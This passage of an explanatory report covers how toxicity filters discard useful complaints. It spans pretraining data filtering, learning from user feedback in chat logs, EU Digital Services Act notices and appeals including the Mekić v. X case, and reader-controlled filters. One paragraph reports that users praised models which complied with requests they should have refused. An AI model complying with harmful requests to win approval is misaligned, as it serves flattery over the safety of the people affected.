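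Rathi and Radford removed individual *tokens* (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. The filter became more effective as models grew, and it still worked with some labelling errors if the model trained for long enough. They also found that they could still train the filtered models to behave properly when asked about medicine. This counts against a general rule that models need to be trained on bad material to handle it well. But facts about medicine are easier to isolate than a hostile tone, which can occur in a text on any subject.

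Filtering also makes sense if people will use a model without further correction. Without it, Li and colleagues' clean model was the less toxic one. In a small early experiment cited in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), models also produced less toxic output when human preferences shaped pretraining than when developers added them later. The 2026 paper's own tests of ordinary use favour introducing safety measures at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

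It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. *No Safe Dose* (2026) studied models that generate images and found that removing unsafe pictures from the training data barely reduced quality. But after further training on safe pictures only, the rate of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3% in the model with the cleanest original training data. The rate rose less, by 4.4 to 6.0 percentage points, in models whose original data included some unsafe pictures. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining language models on text about how AI systems behave had more durable effects, which survived both post-training and another 728 million tokens of unrelated training. Neither study tested abusive language, so developers have to check whether the benefit survives their own post-training.

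Developers can also keep the information in a toxic text without teaching the model to imitate its tone. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that removes toxicity from the text before training. It substantially reduced toxic output, with slightly worse writing and almost no loss on other tasks. In a complaint about a charger fire, this could mean removing the insult but keeping the report of the fire. According to the paper, such changes can shift what a text conveys. The customer's anger, for example, may be evidence of how serious the fault was.

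Another option is to keep toxic text in the training data and label it. In one method that Li and colleagues tested, each training text began with a statement of whether it was toxic, and users of the finished model asked for non-toxic text. Toxicity fell from 41 to 19 on one test but only from 31 to 30 on another. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applies a similar idea after pretraining. It trained a model on persuasive but toxic replies from ChangeMyView, the Reddit debating forum, with an instruction to be mean attached to each example. This was meant to make the model connect the meanness with the instruction. When used without the instruction, the model scored lower for harassment than one trained by a comparison method, for four of the five wordings tried.

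### Complaints in chat logs

People also complain to chatbots, and developers can learn from those complaints. A frustrated user may tell a model exactly what it got wrong, but a toxicity filter can remove the message if it contains an insult.

Developers train models on filtered logs. WildChat-4.8M is a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that it contains 3.20 million conversations after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones (about a third of the original log). The paper uses the collection to build *user simulators*, models that imitate users so that developers can train or test an assistant without people. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) starts from the same filtered collection and removes more conversations that contain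 toxic phrases.

Many of the removed conversations were probably requests for sexual or violent material, not complaints. But simulators trained without examples of abusive customers are likely to be more polite than real users, and an assistant that does well with the simulators may do worse with a furious customer.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) shows how much a single complaint can teach. In its example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no. The model answers with a full sentence, and the user objects. For each word of its answer, the method calculates

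log P(word, given the request and the objection) − log P(word, given the request alone).

Suppose the model gave the word "water" a probability of 0.6 before the objection and 0.03 after it. The result is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3, so training makes the word less likely in that position. If the user had added "you stupid machine" and a filter had discarded the conversation, the model would not have been trained on this correction.

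No study seems to have trained the same model on the same log with and without its hostile messages, so there is little direct evidence about the harm this filtering does. The closest comparison is in *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). In the log they used, users expressed dissatisfaction in 12% of conversations and satisfaction in 5%. Their method treats an answer that a user complained about as the worse of a pair and has the model write the better one using the complaint. They compared it with SPIN, which treats answers users liked as the better of a pair and the model's own new answers as the worse.

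With about 4,000 examples and two rounds of training, the complaint-based method raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on a test of realistic tasks from 48.7 to 51.1, while SPIN reduced it to 37.9. A model twice as large showed the same pattern. But the methods differ in more than their use of complaints. SPIN treats every new answer as inferior, even when it is better than the old one, which could explain much of the decline. Wang and colleagues also selected conversations based on whether users were dissatisfied, not whether they were hostile.

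In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used the content of negative feedback to produce better answers and trained a model on them. This helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. They also found that requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models that complied with requests they should have refused. A developer who removes hostile complaints but keeps all the praise could therefore make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

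Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) are more optimistic in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They asked models to revise 1,000 answers that real users had criticised. Showing the models the criticism raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, because a revision counted as successful if it addressed the criticism, even when the model had not seen it. Human checks also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on these conversations. In a cleaner test, with errors the researchers had planted, the criticism still raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96%.

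The study also gives reason to doubt that automatic grading can replace lost complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real cases in which only the revision made with the user's criticism had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which revision was better. This grading model chose the corrected answer in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. In many of the other cases, it preferred an answer that still contained the fault the user had pointed out.

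## Notices, appeals and filters that keep the criticism

A platform can restrict a complaint without losing it permanently. It can tell the author about the restriction and reconsider the decision, or leave the post online and let readers choose their own filters. Software can also remove the insults from a complaint and keep the facts.

### The duty to give reasons

Authors can't contest a restriction they don't know about. In the final text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) therefore requires platforms to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove or demote a post, cut off payments, or suspend an account. The author must receive it no later than the day the restriction begins. The law's preamble mentions shadowbanning.

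The statement has to cover:

- what the platform did and, where relevant, for how long
- the facts it relied on, and whether software found the post or helped make the decision
- the law or platform rule that the post is supposed to have broken
- how the author can contest the decision

The duty to give reasons applies only if the platform acts because it considers a post illegal or contrary to its terms. Platforms might argue that "borderline" posts comply with their terms and need no notice. A complaint can also reach few people because the feed's ordinary formula ranks it low. Leerssen (2023) proposes that demotion occurs when a platform adjusts a post's relevance score after the feed has calculated it from expected engagement. Under this definition, a platform would owe the author reasons if it halved a complaint's score because a classifier flagged it, but not if its formula favoured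 cheerful posts. Leerssen accepts that this leaves part of a platform's power over ranking unregulated.

Some evidence suggests that explanations change behaviour. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so communities that explain their decisions may differ in other ways.

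### Mekić v. X

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, posted on X about a news article that criticised an EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material. Other users then told him they could no longer find his account. X's software had wrongly associated the post with child sexual exploitation. Filters make a similar error when they classify replies that quote hateful speech as hateful themselves.

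According to the judgment of the Court of Amsterdam (2024), the restriction stopped Mekić's name from appearing as a suggestion when people tried to mention him, removed his posts from search results, and hid them from the timelines of people who didn't follow him. X lifted the restriction the same month, but answered Mekić's first emails with an automatic reply that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". In January 2024, three months after he had complained, X's lawyers confirmed which post had triggered the restriction and that the post had broken no rule.

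Mekić sued without a lawyer, using a European procedure for claims of up to €5,000. X argued that he could still use the main functions of his paid account, and that its terms allowed it to withdraw features at any time and for any reason. The court found those terms unfair to consumers and held that X had broken its contract. It ordered X to:

- refund $1.87 of his subscription
- pay his costs of €162.43
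- give him an effective point of contact, or pay €100 for each day of delay, up to €100,000

The court also found that X had breached its duty to give reasons under Article 17. X argued that the article covers only restrictions on specific posts, and that it had restricted a whole account. The court replied that reducing an account's visibility also reduces the visibility of its posts. But it refused to declare formally that X had acted unlawfully, because Mekić had since learned the reasons and had claimed no harm from the breach. The ruling therefore supports a broad reading of the duty but imposes no penalty for breaching it.

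X told the court that the small-claims procedure allows no appeal. It did appeal in a parallel case, in which Mekić had used data protection law to demand X's internal notes about his account. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in his favour in April 2026. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that the ruling takes effect immediately, but that Mekić would have to go back to court himself if X did not comply.

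Few people would spend two and a half years in court over a restriction that lasted days, although damages could make it more worthwhile. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) mentions a Belgian member of the European Parliament who won about €27,000 from Meta for wrongful and undisclosed visibility restrictions, but under data protection law and for events before the DSA. Mekić could show that his account was missing by searching for it, but an author whose posts merely rank lower in feeds would find that much harder to prove. Leerssen therefore argues that regulators, auditors and researchers with access to platforms' data need to check compliance too.

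### Secrecy as a defence against spam

The main objection to notices is that they would end the secrecy that makes filters harder for spammers to evade. People who coordinate harassment could also share what they learn from the notices.

The DSA partly reflects this argument. Platforms don't have to explain moderating "deceptive high-volume commercial content", such as advertisements spread by bots or fake accounts. A political harassment campaign isn't commercial, so its participants have the same right to reasons as anyone else. The exception can also harm ordinary users. If a platform mistakes a customer's repeated warnings about a charger for commercial spam, it will not tell her, and she is unlikely to discover the mistake.

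Secrecy gives limited protection against determined spammers. They can open a second account and check whether their posts appear in search. Researchers have automated such checks for millions of Twitter profiles. Ordinary customers rarely think to check. Secret demotion in feeds is harder for both groups to detect, which strengthens the case for secrecy there but also makes mistakes more likely to go unnoticed.

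X told the Court of Amsterdam that sending full explanations was disproportionate given the number of posts on its platform. The court rejected this because X had offered no evidence and because the DSA imposes more duties on large platforms. Leerssen agrees that notices can be burdensome and could in theory help people evade moderation, but considers these concerns remote while platforms often give no reasons at all. If the burden became excessive, courts could exempt the mildest restrictions or interpret the spam exception more broadly.

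The Court of Appeal examined the secrecy argument in more detail, reading X's unredacted notes and considering each type of information separately, as ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes. X could not explain how showing Mekić the labels on his own account would help anyone get around its systems, and some of the spam labels were already out of date. But the court let X give only the day of automated actions and withhold the exact times, because bots could exploit knowledge of how quickly the system reacts.

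*Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, an expert opinion on the case by Irion, Leerssen and Metikos, had also argued that the risk of evasion was limited. A customer can appeal if she knows that software classified her post as a threat, even if she isn't told which words raised its score, a detail that would be more useful to a spammer.

### How appeals work in Europe

Under the DSA, users have at least six months to complain to the platform about a moderation decision, free of charge. The period starts when the platform informs them of the decision, so it doesn't run while a restriction is secret. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and software may not make them alone. If Meta's users in the EU can appeal only to AI, as some users reported in July 2026, Meta is breaking this rule.

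An appeal also needs to give the reviewer new information. The European Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain their appeals or provide evidence, so a reviewer might see only the text that had misled the classifier. In November 2026 Meta made a binding commitment to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* confirms that Meta has four months to do so. A customer whose comment "someone will get burned" was removed as a threat could then attach a photograph of the melted charger.

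The commitments spare Meta a possible fine. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) calls the improvements superficial and points out that they do not solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases, and the platform doesn't have to follow its decision. There were eleven such bodies in September 2026. All were free for users, and platforms paid the fees whichever side won. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) argues that the fees reward quantity over quality. A body that earns money from every case has an incentive to handle many cases quickly, including weak ones. Charging users who lose, however, would discourage people with good cases but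 little money.

### What reversal rates measure

Platforms reverse many of the decisions that users contest:

| Period and scope | Appeals | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024, removals by TikTok and Meta | 16 million | 35% |
| Second half of 2025, very large platforms | 45.3 million | 39% |
| First two years of the DSA, all reporting platforms | 165 million | 30% |
| First half of 2025, independent bodies | More than 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |

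The first row comes from PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*. The second comes from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which also counts partial reversals, and TikTok, Meta and Google dominate that row. The last two come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rows overlap and cover different platforms, so they don't show a trend. Platforms also report their own results.

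A reversal rate of 39% does not mean that 39% of all restrictions were wrong, because people who broke no rule have more reason to appeal. Let *e* be the share of restrictions that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly restricted users who appeal, and *b* the share of correctly restricted users who appeal. If reviewers always decide correctly, the reversal rate is

*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

Suppose that 10% of restrictions are wrong, and that 20% of wrongly restricted users appeal, compared with 4% of correctly restricted users. Out of a million restrictions, 20,000 wrongly restricted users and 36,000 correctly restricted users appeal. The platform reverses 36% of the contested decisions, although only 10% of all its decisions were wrong. If both groups had been equally likely to appeal, the same reversal rate would have meant that 36% of all decisions were wrong.

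Meta's estimate that about 9% of its Facebook removals are wrong could be consistent with a reversal rate of 39% if wrongly restricted users were about six and a half times as likely to appeal as correctly restricted users. The comparison is rough because the 39% also covers other companies.

Reviewers also make mistakes. A platform that automatically rejects every appeal has a reversal rate of zero, however many errors it makes. Meta's software automatically rejected the appeal over the Al-Shifa Hospital video, which would count as upholding the original decision. A falling reversal rate can mean that moderation has improved or that reviewers have become less willing to admit mistakes.

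If most of the 17.7 million reversals in the second half of 2025 were justified, platforms made at least several million mistakes in those six months. The true number is higher because many wrongly restricted users never appeal, and users who don't know about a restriction can't appeal it.

The 52% reversal rate at independent bodies is even less representative, because it comes from users persistent enough to seek an outside opinion. Their number is growing. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, Courthouse News reported. Some came from people who wanted a post taken down, so a reversal can also mean that a platform had left up abuse. None of these figures show how many of the restored posts were complaints, warnings or political criticism.

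### Making appeals harder on purpose

Appeals take up reviewers' time, and some consist mainly of abuse. The DSA requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2024) tested a gentler method in *AppealMod*, which asked banned Reddit users for more information before a moderator looked at their appeal. The researchers expected people with insincere appeals to give up and those with a real case to make the effort.

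A randomised experiment ran for four months in a Reddit community with more than 29 million members. In the group with the extra step, moderators had to review only 30% of the initial appeals and less than 10% of those with toxic wording, yet they granted roughly as many appeals as in the control group.

The equal totals don't prove that the same kinds of people succeeded. The added information may have helped some users win appeals they would otherwise have lost, while others with good cases gave up. Someone furious about a wrongful ban may write a toxic appeal and then refuse to fill in a form. People who write poorly in the community's language may also find the extra questions harder to answer.

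AppealMod and the changes at Meta both give the reviewer more information, but users must provide it in AppealMod, while Meta's text box is optional. EU law requires complaint systems to be easy to access and use, which limits how far a platform could copy AppealMod. A short question about what the reviewer should know would probably be easier to defend than a long questionnaire.

### Filters that readers control

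A platform can also leave a post online and let each reader decide how much hostility to see. The software scores each post for hostility, and readers set the score above which posts are hidden. If an insulting complaint about a charger fire scores 0.85, a reader with a threshold of 0.8 won't see it, but a reader who is willing to read insults to get safety warnings can set the threshold at 0.9 and still see it.

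Several products let users control how content is filtered. Gobo, an experimental tool from MIT with a rudeness filter, let people adjust what their feeds showed. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets users subscribe to independent services that label posts, and choose whether to hide posts with a given label, cover them with a warning or show them normally. Instagram's Hidden Words feature filters comments and message requests that contain words on a list, which users can extend.

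Large accounts attract more abuse, so their owners have the most reason to use such filters. Instagram said in October 2022 that more than one in five accounts with over 10,000 followers had switched on Hidden Words, which means that most had not. If most people never change a setting, the platform still decides what they see through its default. Facebook, for example, hides some comments from anyone who hasn't chosen to see all of them. Readers formally have a choice, but many probably just see the comments that pass the platform's threshold.

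People also disagree about who should do the filtering. In *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?*, Jhaver and Zhang (2023) surveyed a representative sample of 984 American adults about hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content. Supporters of free speech were more likely to prefer personal settings. People who thought that such content harms others were more likely to want the platform to act for everyone. Their concern is reasonable, because a personal filter hides content only from the person who uses it. If someone posts a lie about a teacher, other people can still read it after the teacher filters it out.

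Another option is to hide hostile replies but list them on a separate page, as X does. Readers can then recover the criticism and judge whether hiding it was fair. The list also puts pressure on whoever hid the replies, since buyers in the advertising experiments lost interest in a brand when they saw that it was hiding attacks. But readers have to know that the page exists and open it.

Personal filters inherit the classifier's errors. If it scores posts in African-American English too high, readers who choose strict settings will see fewer complaints in that dialect. They may not notice, just as they wouldn't if the platform had hidden the complaints. A filter that shows how many posts it has hidden, and lets the reader open them, reduces this problem with little downside.

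### Separating the complaint from the insult

A platform can try to change the tone of an angry complaint instead of just showing or hiding it. It can do this before the author posts or after the message reaches the recipient.

#### Before posting

Users posted 69% of their replies unchanged after seeing the Twitter warnings described earlier. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, a randomised experiment by Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022), users who could receive the warning posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. They also wrote fewer offensive tweets later. The benefit is modest, but nobody lost a post against their will. The experiment did not measure whether the revised tweets still made the same point.

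A language model can also suggest the new wording. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired Americans who disagreed about gun control for online conversations. In some pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3 for rephrasing their messages more politely or with more understanding of the other side. These participants could use a suggestion or send their own words. They accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, so most people seem willing to accept such help when they can decline it.

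Their conversation partners rated the discussion more highly and became more willing to respect the other side's right to its views. Opinions about gun control did not change systematically, so the software did not push people towards one position. But the participants were study volunteers talking to one stranger, and a customer reporting a desk fire may be less patient with software that suggests kinder wording.

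#### After posting

A company can leave the original complaint in public and have software prepare a calmer version for its staff. Staff could find more fault reports this way than with a filter. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 comments a day, staff found four of the 20 fault reports without a filter and six or seven with one. Suppose a language model instead reads every comment and passes on 18 of the 20 fault reports, plus 40 other comments by mistake. Staff then have 58 comments to read.

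The numbers are invented, and the result depends on whether the model preserves the important details. The angry charger customer reported four things: a fire, bad advice from customer service, a cable end that melts, and a demand to withdraw the product. Consider two possible summaries:

| Summary | What survives |
|---|---|
| "Customer unhappy about overheating and poor support." | The bad advice, vaguely. The fire has become overheating, and the cable and the recall are missing. |
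| "Charger set fire to a desk. Support blamed the socket, but the cable end melts. Wants the product withdrawn." | All four points |

Both summaries would get a low toxicity score, so a test that measured only politeness would rate them about equally. A better test would list the claims in the original and check which ones a person can still find in the new version. It should give extra weight to rare and serious claims, because a summary of 100 complaints may say that customers dislike the heat but leave out the only report of a fire.

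Even an accurate summary removes the anger, so staff could see a label such as "very angry" next to it and open the original if needed. Staff should always see threats in their original wording, since someone has to decide whether to call the police.

If a platform rewrites a customer's comment to soften it and displays the result under her name, readers will attribute words to her that she didn't choose. The platform can avoid this by suggesting a change before she posts, or by showing a private summary that is clearly labelled as a summary.

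### Which loss each measure repairs

The measures help different people, so a platform that adopts one of them may leave the other losses untouched.

| Measure | Author | Criticised party | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learns of the restriction and can respond | Gains only if the author complains again elsewhere | No direct benefit |
| Appeal | Can get the post back | May see the complaint, but late | Gets a corrected label if the platform records the reversal |
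| Readers' own filters | Keeps part of the audience | Sees the complaint if its own filter allows | Can learn from the original, which stays online |
| Prompt to reword | Keeps the post but may give up on it | Gets a calmer complaint | Sees fewer examples of angry but legitimate criticism |
| Private summary | Keeps the post and its wording | Gets the facts without the abuse | Can learn from the original |

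Notices and appeals mainly help authors, and they work slowly. If an independent body takes 90 days to restore a warning about a charger, the manufacturer may have sold thousands more by then. A platform could shorten the delay by reviewing appeals about safety first, but people would soon learn to mention safety in unrelated appeals.

Decisions reversed on appeal can improve later classifiers, but they are a selective sample because only some authors know about a restriction and contest it. A platform that retrained mainly on appeals would learn most from its most persistent users. It would still need to review randomly chosen posts to find the errors that nobody contested.

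Prompts that ask customers to reword a complaint can get it through a strict filter on the same day, which helps the manufacturer and its customers. But if the prompts work well, the public record will contain few complaints that are both furious and justified. A model trained on that record would have fewer examples from which to learn the difference between an angry customer and an abusive one.

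Private summaries and readers' own filters preserve the most information because the original stays online. This harms the targets of abuse and the bystanders who still see it. That harm may be acceptable when a customer calls a company's staff idiots. But if someone publishes an employee's address with a threat, the platform should remove the post for everyone, even if it also explains how a charger caught fire. The platform can still pass the explanation on to the manufacturer.
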